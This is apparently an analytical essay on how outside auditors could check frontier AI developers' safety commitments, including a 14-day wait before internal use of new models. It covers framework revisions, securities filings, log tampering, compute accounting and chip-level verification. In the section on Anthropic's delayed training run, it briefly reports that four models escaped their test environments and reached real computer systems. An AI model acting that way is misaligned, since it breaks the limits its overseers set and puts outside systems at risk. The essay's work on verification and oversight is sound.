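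An auditor can sometimes learn more from when a standard changed than from how its wording changed. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of protections so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under those protections. The company said that misuse of weapons knowledge was more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. That may well be right, but an auditor would need the dated drafts of the threat analysis, and any internal report on whether the company could meet the earlier standard in time, to find out whether the reasoning came before the release deadline.

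Companies can also drop a whole category of risk from their safety frameworks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported on 16 April 2025 that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. After a change like this, no test result in that category can trigger the framework's precautions. The company might still address the risk in other ways, so an auditor should ask which policy now covers it and whether that policy can stop a release.

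A threshold can stop constraining a company even if nobody edits it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's models had become too capable for its formal tests. When a model passed every test for a dangerous ability, the company acknowledged that the situation was confusing and went ahead on its own judgement. The reviewer argues that a company in this position should either assume the model has the ability or find better tests. In Anthropic's defence, passing an easy test does not prove that a model is dangerous. But if the company decides that a test was too easy only after a model has passed it, the test no longer provides a margin. The evidence to look for is a statement, written before the test, of what the company would do at each result.

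Published revisions are the easiest changes in this section to trace, provided that the company keeps its old versions, since the latest version alone doesn't show what changed. Anthropic's changelog lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. In April, for instance, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Other changes were harder to classify. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July, and said the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

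A single word can change which models a commitment covers. Five days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) corrected a commitment it had misquoted in the system card, changing "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models". The new wording matched the original promise, so Anthropic had not weakened the commitment. But without the dated correction, an auditor might have held the company to the wrong version.

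### One document for the law and another for practice

Mowshowitz is partly right to charge in thezvi that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and another "for real". When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The February 2026 policy also leaves any legal requirements it does not cover to separate documents.

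The legal framework is broader than the voluntary policy in one respect, because it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund note that in February the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations.

Keeping the two documents separate limits what the law can protect. In the same announcement, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition grew. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company publicly gave up its general commitment to pause. It made this change in the voluntary document, which the state's attorney general probably cannot enforce.

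An auditor can compare the two texts and list every promise that appears in only one. It is harder to learn which document the staff follow. The records of a release decision would help, because they should show which thresholds the decision-makers applied and whose approval they sought. If the minutes cite only the voluntary policy, and someone completed the legal paperwork after the decision, that would support Mowshowitz's charge. If the company held back a model because of a requirement in the legal framework, that would be good evidence against it.

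## What can an auditor establish from documents and outside signs?

An auditor who has never been inside a company can often work out when it released a model and how long outside testers had it beforehand. It is much harder to work out what the company's own staff did with the model before release, because nobody outside the company sees that.

### Evidence from outside the company

| Evidence | What it can establish | Weakness when checking a wait |
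|---|---|---|
| Release date | When the public could first use the model | Gives no starting date for the wait |
| System card | What the company claims to have tested | The company chooses the contents |
| An evaluator's own access records | When that evaluator could first run a given version | Cover no other tester or version |
| Behaviour of the public model | A date after which some training took place | Carries no trace of earlier use |
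| Securities filing | What the company told investors, at legal risk | Often vague about dates |
| Staff interviews | What people with first-hand knowledge are willing to tell | Staff may not know, or may keep quiet |
| Whistleblowers | A specific breach, sometimes with documents | Their silence proves little |

An auditor can sometimes detect a false date by questioning the public model. Suppose a company says that it finished training on 1 December and released the model two months later, on 1 February. With web search switched off, the model correctly describes an earthquake that happened on 10 January. Unless the company put the news into the model's instructions, some training took place after the earthquake, so training ended at most 22 days before release. A model that cannot describe events in January may still have been trained that month, because developers often collect data months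 earlier and many exercises used late in training contain no news.

Testing the public model cannot show whether staff used it early. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues more broadly that auditors also need to examine a model's internal workings, code, training data and documentation. An auditor with black-box access can only give the model inputs and read its outputs, and will miss any fault that those inputs do not trigger. For a waiting period, the documentation matters most. Running a model does not change its weights, so even an auditor with a complete copy could not tell whether anyone had used it on day 5.

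Staff can fill some of that gap. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but warn that employees may also censor themselves.

An auditor has to choose carefully whom to interview. If ten of a company's 1,000 employees know about a breach and the auditor interviews 30 people at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the ten is about 26 percent. If all ten belong to a research group of 50 and the auditor interviews 30 people from that group, the auditor is almost certain to meet one, though that person would still have to answer honestly.

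A whistleblower can come forward without waiting for an interview, but takes a personal risk. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed federal framework would protect whistleblowers and impose civil penalties for false statements.

Auditors should not read much into the absence of a complaint or an incident report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, so a regulator who looked only at reported incidents would have missed it. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the European AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may partly explain this, so this does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything.

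### Why two dates can expose a false claim

Suppose a company releases a model on 20 March and says that an outside evaluator had access to it for 14 days beforehand. The evaluator's records show that its access began on 12 March, so it had only eight days and the claim is false, whatever the company's logs show. The company cannot easily falsify either date, because thousands of customers saw the release and the evaluator kept its own emails and test results.

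An auditor needs both the release date and the date testing began. With only the release date, the company could claim any start date for testing. The claim also has to name the evaluator and the version, or the company could reply that it meant a different evaluator or an earlier checkpoint. Even then, the check may fail if a confidentiality agreement prevents the evaluator from sharing its dates.

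Nobody outside the company can observe when a required wait before internal use starts or ends. It starts when the company finishes training the model and ends when a researcher first uses it, and the company's own computers record both events. If training ended on 1 March and researchers began using the model on 6 March, before the required wait was over, the company could hide the breach by recording an earlier end to training or a later first use. No customer or evaluator would have a date that contradicted the false record.

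Public remarks are usually too vague to help. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained its Sonnet model nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one about seven months before his remark and the other about three. Depending on which he meant, the gap between training and release was two to nine months, so an auditor could not use the remark to check a 14-day wait.

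### Did Anthropic delay its training run?

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining shows how much an outsider can learn from public documents. The company described a delay twice in five weeks, first in the registration statement (S-1) for its stock market listing and then in Amodei's essay.

| | S-1, 26 October 2026 | Essay, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | "For more than a month" | "At least six weeks" |
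| Dates | "Recently" decided | From November to January |
| Purpose | Protect model weights and intellectual property from theft | Improve security and alignment |
| Context | A risk to revenue and competitive position | A voluntary safety measure |

The blog Tech Trenches questions how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, arguing that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining begin. Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough to proceed.

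The blog may overstate the first point. By its own account, METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, so they could have seen a training schedule. However, METR's published estimate concerned how fast Anthropic was improving its models and does not confirm the delay.

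The two descriptions are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month and both mention security. Tech Trenches treats them as the same delay, which is the most natural reading, but an outsider cannot rule out two delays, one decided before the October filing and another added in November. The months in the essay don't settle the length either. Moving a start from November to January could take anywhere from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January), and "at least six weeks" rules out only delays shorter than 42 days.

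The purpose also seems to have expanded between the two documents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* mentions only theft among the filing's reasons. Anthropic may have added the alignment work later, or left it out of a passage written for investors. An auditor could tell which from dated minutes of the decision.

Those minutes would also help to test Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted the delay. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that four models had got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV reports that the company responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments. As NDTV describes it, the filing does not link these events to the pretraining delay, but an auditor would still want to know whether the people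 who postponed the run had just read the incident reports.

The filing only weakly confirms the essay, because Anthropic wrote both. It does show that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay, since the company had told investors about a delay five weeks earlier.

### What legal liability adds

A company takes a greater legal risk when it lies in a share offering than when it exaggerates in an ordinary blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Amodei's essay also carried some legal risk, because Anthropic's shares were already trading, but investors suing over it for securities fraud would generally have to prove that he made a false statement knowingly or recklessly.

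Tech Trenches is hostile to Anthropic, but it accepts that this gives the filing some weight and believes the company did postpone something. But government officials did not check the claim. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

Liability also offers little protection against this kind of false claim. Suppose Anthropic had never delayed anything. Investors who believed the filing would have thought the company was moving more slowly than it was, so they would probably have paid less for the shares, and would struggle to show that the false statement had cost them money. Securities law gives much stronger protection when a company hides bad news.

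The essay could mislead investors in the opposite direction if they valued Anthropic's caution. The shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day the essay appeared, according to WPXI, though the price alone cannot show why investors bought. If they bought because of a delay that never took place, they would have a clearer case for damages.

Companies preparing to go public also have good reason to disclose every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes many alarming possibilities but notes, citing the finance professor Jay Ritter, that long lists of risks are common. Most of these lists cover things that might happen. The delay is more useful evidence because Anthropic reported it as a decision it had already made, and an investigator with the company's records could show whether that was true.

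Legal liability does not oblige Anthropic to delay its next model. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in thezvi, the company indicated in the filing that it would host embedded evaluators on its own but would otherwise pace frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later it announced several measures that it was taking alone. This move toward more caution is welcome, but the company could change course again without having said anything false in October.

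The best evidence of the delay would be a training plan dated before October, together with the decision to postpone and the system record of when pretraining began. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports, from the prospectus, that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, so the delay might also show in the bills from Anthropic's computing suppliers. But those bills might hardly change, because the company can use the same machines for other research while it waits.

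A reviewer could also check whether Anthropic used the extra weeks for their stated purpose. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Repair records and staff assignments have dates, which the reviewer could compare with the dates of the delay. The total of 18,000 is weak evidence by itself, because most of the problems could be minor. The reviewer would need to know how serious they were, how many the company fixed because of the delay, and what standard it had set for starting the run.

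### What a compliance review can conclude

In a compliance review, an outsider sees some of these records. Homewood and colleagues divide the possible sources into four kinds. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and published policies, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports, show how it turns those intentions into instructions. Operational sources, including staff interviews, show whether people follow the instructions. Technical sources include code and monitoring systems.

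For a 14-day wait, the structural sources would include the rule and the name of the person responsible for it. The procedural sources might include instructions for opening access on day 15. A reviewer who saw only these could confirm that the company had a sensible procedure, but would need interviews and usage logs to confirm that anyone had followed it.

Homewood and colleagues suggest three designs for a review, which differ greatly in how much they reveal.

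| Design | Sources the reviewer sees | What the public learns | What the company does about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Structural | That a review took place | Delays nothing |
| More ambitious | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | The overall result | Delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas |
| Comprehensive | All four kinds | A summary report | Delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |

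A company that chose the minimalist design could truthfully announce that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance, even if the firm had seen no usage logs. The public would not learn what the firm had concluded. Readers of such an announcement should check which records the firm examined.

The choice of reviewer matters too. Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security auditors, AI auditors and evaluation organisations such as METR, where one of the paper's authors works. An accountant knows how to trace a missing record, but may not notice that a computing job labelled "evaluation" actually trained a model. An evaluator is more likely to notice this, but may depend on the company it is reviewing for access to its next model. The more ambitious design combines one of the Big Four accounting firms with an evaluation organisation, and the comprehensive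 one adds subject experts to the accountants.

Reviewers can make a rule easier to check by translating it into controls, meaning specific safeguards that someone can test. For the 14-day wait, these might require the company to:

- block research staff from a new model by default
- record every use of the model, with the time and the user
- have a named manager approve each exemption before work starts.

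The reviewer could then try to open a new model from an ordinary research account, or pick ten exemptions and look for the approvals. If the manager signed three of the approvals after the work had begun, the company has a written control that it does not consistently apply.

Reviews create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open and making them read sensitive documents in a secure room. A review of a waiting period can avoid much of this risk because the reviewer needs times, users and job descriptions, but not a copy of the model's weights.

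A compliance review usually doesn't assess whether the rule itself was good enough. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, provided for an outside review about once a year that would cover procedural compliance but not substantive outcomes.

Vague rules can make it hard to tell whether a company complied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores depend on a demanding benchmark that one of the paper's authors helped develop, and they measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

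The paper's findings on wording matter more for a reviewer than its scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. If a company promises only that it may consider a pause, a reviewer can hardly find a breach when it continues development. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic's 14-day limit is much more precise, and a reviewer with reliable dates could tell whether the company had kept to it, although what qualifies for the safety work exemption could still be disputed.

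### How much is a clean log worth?

Suppose an auditor is 80 percent confident that a company respected its waiting period. The company then hands over its own usage log, which shows no forbidden use. The auditor assumes that a company that complied would produce a clean log 98 percent of the time, with recording errors accounting for the rest. A company that broke the rule might leave machines out of the log, mislabel jobs or alter entries, so the auditor assumes it would produce a clean log 70 percent of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

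Imagine 1,000 such companies. Of the 800 that complied, 784 have clean logs. Of the 200 that did not, 140 have clean logs too. The chance that a company with a clean log complied is therefore:

784 ÷ (784 + 140) = 85 percent

The log has raised the auditor's confidence by only five percentage points. Now suppose the auditor instead gets a clean record from an independent source, which a violator could fake only 10 percent of the time. Only 20 of the 200 violators would pass:

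784 ÷ (784 + 20) = 97.5 percent

The independent record also makes the result depend less on what the auditor believed at the start.

| Confidence before seeing any record | After a clean log from the developer | After a clean independent record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 91% |
| 80% | 85% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 96% | 99.5% |

More logs from the developer could make up the difference, but the auditor would need about seven, each of which a violator would have to falsify separately. If one manager could edit all seven, the last six would add almost no evidence.

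The developer's log is still worth requesting, because it may show a violation. Under the same assumptions, 60 of the 200 companies that broke the rule would have a log with a forbidden entry, and so would 16 of the 800 that complied, in error. Finding such an entry would therefore cut the auditor's confidence that the company complied from 80 percent to 21 percent.

The most important assumption is how often a violator can produce a clean log. Evidence from shipping gives some reason to set that figure high. International rules generally entitle seafarers to at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days, and ships keep records of rest for inspectors. For *A Culture of Adjustment* (2020), Baumler, Bhatia and Kitada of the World Maritime University interviewed seafarers and others in the industry and found that crews commonly adjusted these records to show enough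 rest, and that understaffing was a major cause.

Interviews of this kind can explain why people falsify records, but they cannot show what share of violations goes unrecorded, so they do not confirm the figure of 70 percent. Records can also be harder to falsify at AI companies than on ships. Seafarers often fill in their own hours, while software can log each use of a model automatically, and a researcher may have no permission to change the entries. Running the model on a machine that the log does not cover would be easier than altering the log. Still, a research team with a deadline and access to a better model has much the same reason to break a rule as an officer whose ship has to sail that night.

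Inspectors can catch false rest hours by comparing them with records made for another purpose. If an officer's log shows him asleep from 22:00 to 06:00, but the port's cargo records show his signature at 01:30, one of the two is wrong. An auditor inside an AI company can make similar comparisons using code changes, computing bills and staff messages. If the usage log dates a model's first research use to day 15, but an engineer thanked a colleague on day 6 for code the model had written, the auditor has found a contradiction. The company owns all these records, but different teams keep them for different reasons, and someone hiding a breach would have to make them all agree.

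## Can fingerprints, signed logs and hardware records prove the wait?

A hash lets a developer prove that a set of weights existed by a certain date, but not that nobody used those weights during the next 14 days or that the developer had no other model. To verify those two claims, an auditor needs a complete record of what the developer's chips did. Most tools that could produce such a record without relying on the developer's word are still only designs.

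### How a filed hash works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file into a short string of characters. A widely used one, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or several terabytes of model weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. No one can work the weights out from the string either, so a developer can give the string to an auditor without revealing the model.

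Under the rule that annawang proposes, with the wait set at 14 days, the check could have four steps:

1. On 1 March, the developer saves a checkpoint, computes its hash and sends the hash to the auditor.
2. The auditor records when the hash arrived and returns a signed receipt.
3. On 15 March, the developer loads the weights onto the machines its researchers use.
4. The auditor computes the hash of the loaded weights and compares it with the one from 1 March.

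If the two hashes match, the file in use on 15 March already existed on 1 March, because the developer could not have computed the hash it filed that day without the finished checkpoint.

The match does not show whether anyone tested or used the model in the 14 days in between. Until someone opens the file, the auditor can't be sure that it contains a model, because nobody can tell from a hash what kind of file it came from.

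A mismatch, however, can have a harmless cause. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits before deploying it, which makes it cheaper to run. This changes the hash, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. The developer could file a hash for each converted version, or give the auditor the conversion program to rerun on the original.

The weights are also only part of an AI system. New instructions, tools or filters can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, describes helping SpaceXAI publish a recommendation engine and notes that releasing the weights alone would not have identified the system. Tang gives operating systems as a better example, because their makers can give every component its own hash. An AI developer could likewise file hashes of the weights, the standing instructions and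 the surrounding software. An auditor checking a wait mainly needs the hash of the weights, but one checking whether test results apply to the system in use needs all the hashes.

Step 4 is the easiest to cheat. If the developer's own staff run the hashing program, they can point it at the filed checkpoint while researchers work with a different one. Tang writes that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one they are using, or that the inspection transcript is complete.

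### Checkpoints missing from the list

The central problem in proving a wait is showing that the records are complete, meaning that they omit nothing they should contain. An auditor can check a list of checkpoints efficiently by examining a random sample, but only if the list is complete.

If 2 percent of the checkpoints on a very long list broke the rule, the chance that a random sample of n contains no violations is 0.98^n. This falls below 5 percent at n = 149, so a sample of about 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. Dividing 3 by the violation rate, a shortcut testers use for failure rates, also gives 150. On a short list, the auditor has to examine a much larger share of the checkpoints.

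| Checkpoints on the list | Number that broke the rule | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 2 percent | 149 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 138 |
| 100 | 2 | 78 |
| 100 | 1 | 95 |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If the auditor misses half of them even on close examination, the first sample has to grow from about 150 to about 300.

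Random sampling works best against carelessness, which tends to affect many checkpoints. A company that broke the rule only once, with its best model, would probably go undetected. An auditor who sampled 150 of 1,000 checkpoints would have a 15 percent chance of picking the offending one. Auditors should always examine the most capable checkpoints and sample only from the rest.

Sampling cannot find a checkpoint that the company never listed. Even if the auditor examined all 1,000 checkpoints on the list, researchers could be using another one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI training through the chips, Shavit (2023) encourages companies to publish hashed records of their large training runs. He warns that these records would not prove that the companies hadn't also trained undisclosed models.

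Some omissions leave a visible gap. If a developer normally saves a checkpoint every 10,000 training steps and its list jumps from 20,000 to 40,000, the auditor can ask what happened to the checkpoint at 30,000. This check does not help when the developer has left out an entire training run.

The auditor might instead search the company's machines for the listed hashes to see whether anyone loaded a model too early. That would catch an honest mistake, but a researcher who wanted to avoid detection could change one weight, which would give the copy a new hash and leave its abilities intact.

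### Logs that are hard to rewrite

Two ordinary kinds of record can help find unlisted models. Access logs record each time a person or program opens a file, and scheduler logs record which job ran on which machines. Before anyone can use a checkpoint, a machine must load its weights. If the access log shows that 64 machines loaded a new checkpoint on day 3, but the scheduler log shows that only 48 of them were assigned to safety tests, the auditor can ask what the other 16 were doing.

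A company could edit both logs before the auditor arrives. An append-only log makes such edits much harder to hide. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash that follows. The company sends the latest hash to the auditor at regular intervals. If it sends one at midnight on day 6 and later deletes an entry from that afternoon, the remaining log no longer produces the auditor's hash. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites.

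A company that sends a hash of its log once a week has up to a week to rewrite recent entries, which is half of a 14-day wait. With hourly hashes, it would have to decide to hide something within an hour. Even then, the log protects only what someone has entered, so if a machine never reports to it, the sequence of hashes will show no sign of a problem.

Digital signatures add evidence of which machine or person made an entry. Each signer holds a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026, federal agencies and companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. If someone learned to break an older signature scheme, they could forge an entry and give it an earlier date. An auditor who already held the log's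 hash could still detect the forgery, because hash functions are much less exposed to quantum attack. This is a good reason to keep copies of the hashes outside the company rather than rely on signatures alone.

Someone also has to read the records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in from about 1,300 AI agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. METR had to use AI models for much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on them, and its staff still had doubts about whether those models had described the agents' behaviour accurately.

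Checking dates takes far less work than reading log entries, because a simple program can search millions of them for any use of a new model before day 15. Auditors have to read the entries only if the rule exempts safety work, as Anthropic's does.

### What automatic records did for trucking

American trucking has been a large field test of automatic records. Federal rules limit how long truckers can drive without rest, and many used to record their own hours on paper. From 18 December 2017, most had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves.

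In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied what happened next. According to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, they combined millions of driver inspections with all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. That period includes almost a year before the rule, about three months of light enforcement and several months of strict enforcement. They also compared carriers of different sizes, which helps because the rule changed less for large carriers that already used such devices.

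*Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the most serious violations of the limits on drivers' hours fell by roughly 36 percent soon after the rule took effect, and by more than 50 percent under strict enforcement. The true improvement may have been larger, because inspectors could not count violations that drivers had hidden in paper logs.

In 2015 the Department of Transportation expected the monitoring devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But Scott and his co-authors found no fall in crashes among small carriers. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes rose 11.6 percent for independent owner-operators and 9 percent for carriers with two to 20 trucks.

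National crash totals look milder. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report*, which describes an early version of the study, gives an average of 1,717 truck crashes a week before the rule, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 afterwards. Crashes were about 11 percent higher during light enforcement than before the rule, but that period ran through the winter, so bad weather could explain part of the increase. The totals show neither a lasting rise in crashes nor the promised improvement.

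Unsafe driving increased, especially among smaller carriers. Scott told FreightWaves that their drivers received more speeding tickets, which he thought made sense because strict limits on their hours forced them to work faster. The study draws on offense displacement, a theory from criminology that people who can no longer break one rule undetected will break another that is harder to monitor.

If an automatic log made it impossible for an AI company to use a new model for research before day 15, staff under pressure might rush the safety tests to avoid further delay, or relabel research as safety work. Either way, the log would show perfect compliance with the 14-day wait, so an auditor would also need to check the quality of the tests.

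AI companies could also copy how the trucking rule deals with incomplete records. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the device must track every mile the vehicle covers, including miles not assigned to a driver. A driver who forgets or chooses not to log in therefore leaves unexplained miles in the record.

### Accounting for every chip

The closest equivalent in AI is compute accounting, in which an auditor compares the total work a company's chips could have done with the work the company has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks: checking that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the developer claims, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for the chips in known data centres and searching for hidden ones.

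A company with 100,000 chips has 1.4 million chip-days available over 14 days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. If its logs account for 97 percent of them, 42,000 chip-days are missing. Shavit's figures give an idea of what that could hide. Training a model like PaLM, which Google introduced in 2022, would take about 29,600 chip-days on Nvidia H100s running at full speed, so it would fit. A training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations would take 1.47 million chip-days, 35 times the missing amount.

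Compute accounting can therefore rule out a secret training run at the largest scale even if the logs are slightly incomplete. It is much less effective at detecting secret use of an existing model. The missing 3 percent equals 3,000 chips working throughout the wait. If one copy of the new model needs 16 chips, researchers could run 187 copies at once. Ten copies would need only 160 chips, or 0.16 percent of the total, and broken or idle machines could easily explain a gap that small.

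Baker and colleagues study rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months, so their methods suit a limit on training better than a two-week ban on research use. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is closer to that length, but a small team could still do valuable work with far fewer chips.

An auditor also needs a figure for total chip use that doesn't come from the company. For rented chips, the cloud provider has its own usage records. In the company's own data centres, the auditor could meter power consumption to estimate how hard the chips worked. But power use does not reveal which model was running. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Meters can show that the company left work out of its log, but the auditor would still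 have to find out what that work was.

### Chips that record what they run

Under Shavit's proposal, the chips would keep the record. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip's work, copy the part of the model in its memory, and store a hash of the copy where the company could not alter it. The moments have to be random because a company that knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just before each copy.

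The company would also keep a full record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the company which training run produced each one. They could then repeat short segments of that run and check whether they got nearly the same weights. To protect trade secrets, they would do this on separate machines that both sides trusted, with no outside connection.

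The number of chips to inspect follows from the sampling calculation above, adjusted because a chip that took part in a violation may not have saved a copy during the period. If chips save copies at random, f times a day on average, the chance that a given chip saves at least one in T days is 1 − e^(−fT). For one copy every ten days and a 30-day period, that is about 95 percent. If 2 percent of the chips took part in a forbidden training run throughout the period, inspectors would need to examine about 157 chips, instead of 149, for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them.

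Large training runs are easy to catch because they use many chips. Shavit estimates that an owner of 100,000 chips would have to be inspected 771 times a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting each training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days. For a run more than ten times larger, 60 inspections a year would be enough. He estimates that detecting runs of about 10^25 operations worldwide, across ten million chips of a faster type, would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

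A breach of a 14-day research ban would be harder to find. Shavit thinks chips could record the weights of models in use as well as those in training. If researchers secretly used a new model on 200 of the company's 100,000 chips for the full 14 days, inspectors would have to examine about 2,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If they used it for only one day, the number would rise to more than 15,000. Recording the weights more often would reduce these numbers, but each recording interrupts the chip's work and may make other chips wait.

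Nobody had built this system when Shavit described it, and he lists several unsolved problems. A chip cannot easily distinguish training a neural network from modelling the climate. Researchers had already found ways to fake the training records used in the best available checking method. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Storing the records would also be expensive, because a single checkpoint can be terabytes in size. He notes that companies would accept an extra cost of 1 percent of their computing budget far more readily than 20 percent.

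Baker and colleagues offer two alternatives that engineers could add to existing chips. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors would measure things like power use. A verifier could then check both against the declared work. Taps create a security risk, because access to the traffic between chips would be useful to anyone trying to steal a model.

Other designs would prevent a violation instead of recording it. In workload approval, a chip would run a job only if a verifier had signed it. To enforce a waiting period, the verifier could refuse to sign research jobs that used weights filed less than 14 days earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method's feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take two to five years. It also warns that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's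 algorithms, which developers want to protect.

### Proof without disclosure

Two other methods would let a developer prove something about a model while keeping its weights secret. One uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the tests, and neither side sees the other's material. The enclave returns the test score with the hashes of the weights and the tests, and signs all three. If the hash of the weights matches the one filed on 1 March, the auditor knows that those weights produced the score.

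This would fix much of the weakness in step 4 of the hash check, because the machine that ran the model would also identify it. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues say that some security features of this kind are already common, but also describe severe security challenges, including suppliers that a verifier may not trust. Shavit points out that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, though this usually leaves damage that an inspector could find.

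The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses mathematics in place of trusted hardware. The developer proves a statement, such as "the weights with this hash gave this answer to this question", and the auditor can check the proof without learning anything else. To produce the proof, the developer has to convert the model's calculations into a form the auditor can verify, which takes far more computing than running the model.

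By 2023, researchers had used cryptographic proofs to show that a neural network had run correctly. Shavit judged such methods too inefficient for the largest training runs.

Neither method can show that a company has accounted for all its use of a model. A company could run an honest test in an enclave while its researchers used the same weights on ordinary machines. It could also prove in zero knowledge that its usage log records no forbidden use, without showing anyone the log. If the company had kept some machines out of the log, the proof would still be mathematically sound, but it wouldn't rule out forbidden use on those machines.

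### What is ready to use

Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews, and published their work before formal peer review. They found plausible ways to address every obstacle they identified, but they expect companies or states to be able to get around the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress. David (in Somerville) likewise wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. David is a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI for the research, so this is weaker evidence than a specialist review.

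| Tool | What it could show about a wait | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Filed hash | These exact weights existed by the filing date | In wide use for other software |
| Append-only log | Nobody altered an entry after the auditor received the log's hash | In wide use for website certificates |
| Secure enclave | Which weights a particular machine tested or ran | Some versions commonplace; strong protection against tampering unsolved |
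| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated result came from the filed weights | Demonstrated for running neural networks; too costly for the largest training runs in 2023 |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared jobs explain the chips' activity | Analysis methods and suitable devices still need research |
| Random copies of chip memory | Which weights an inspected chip held | Design from 2023 |
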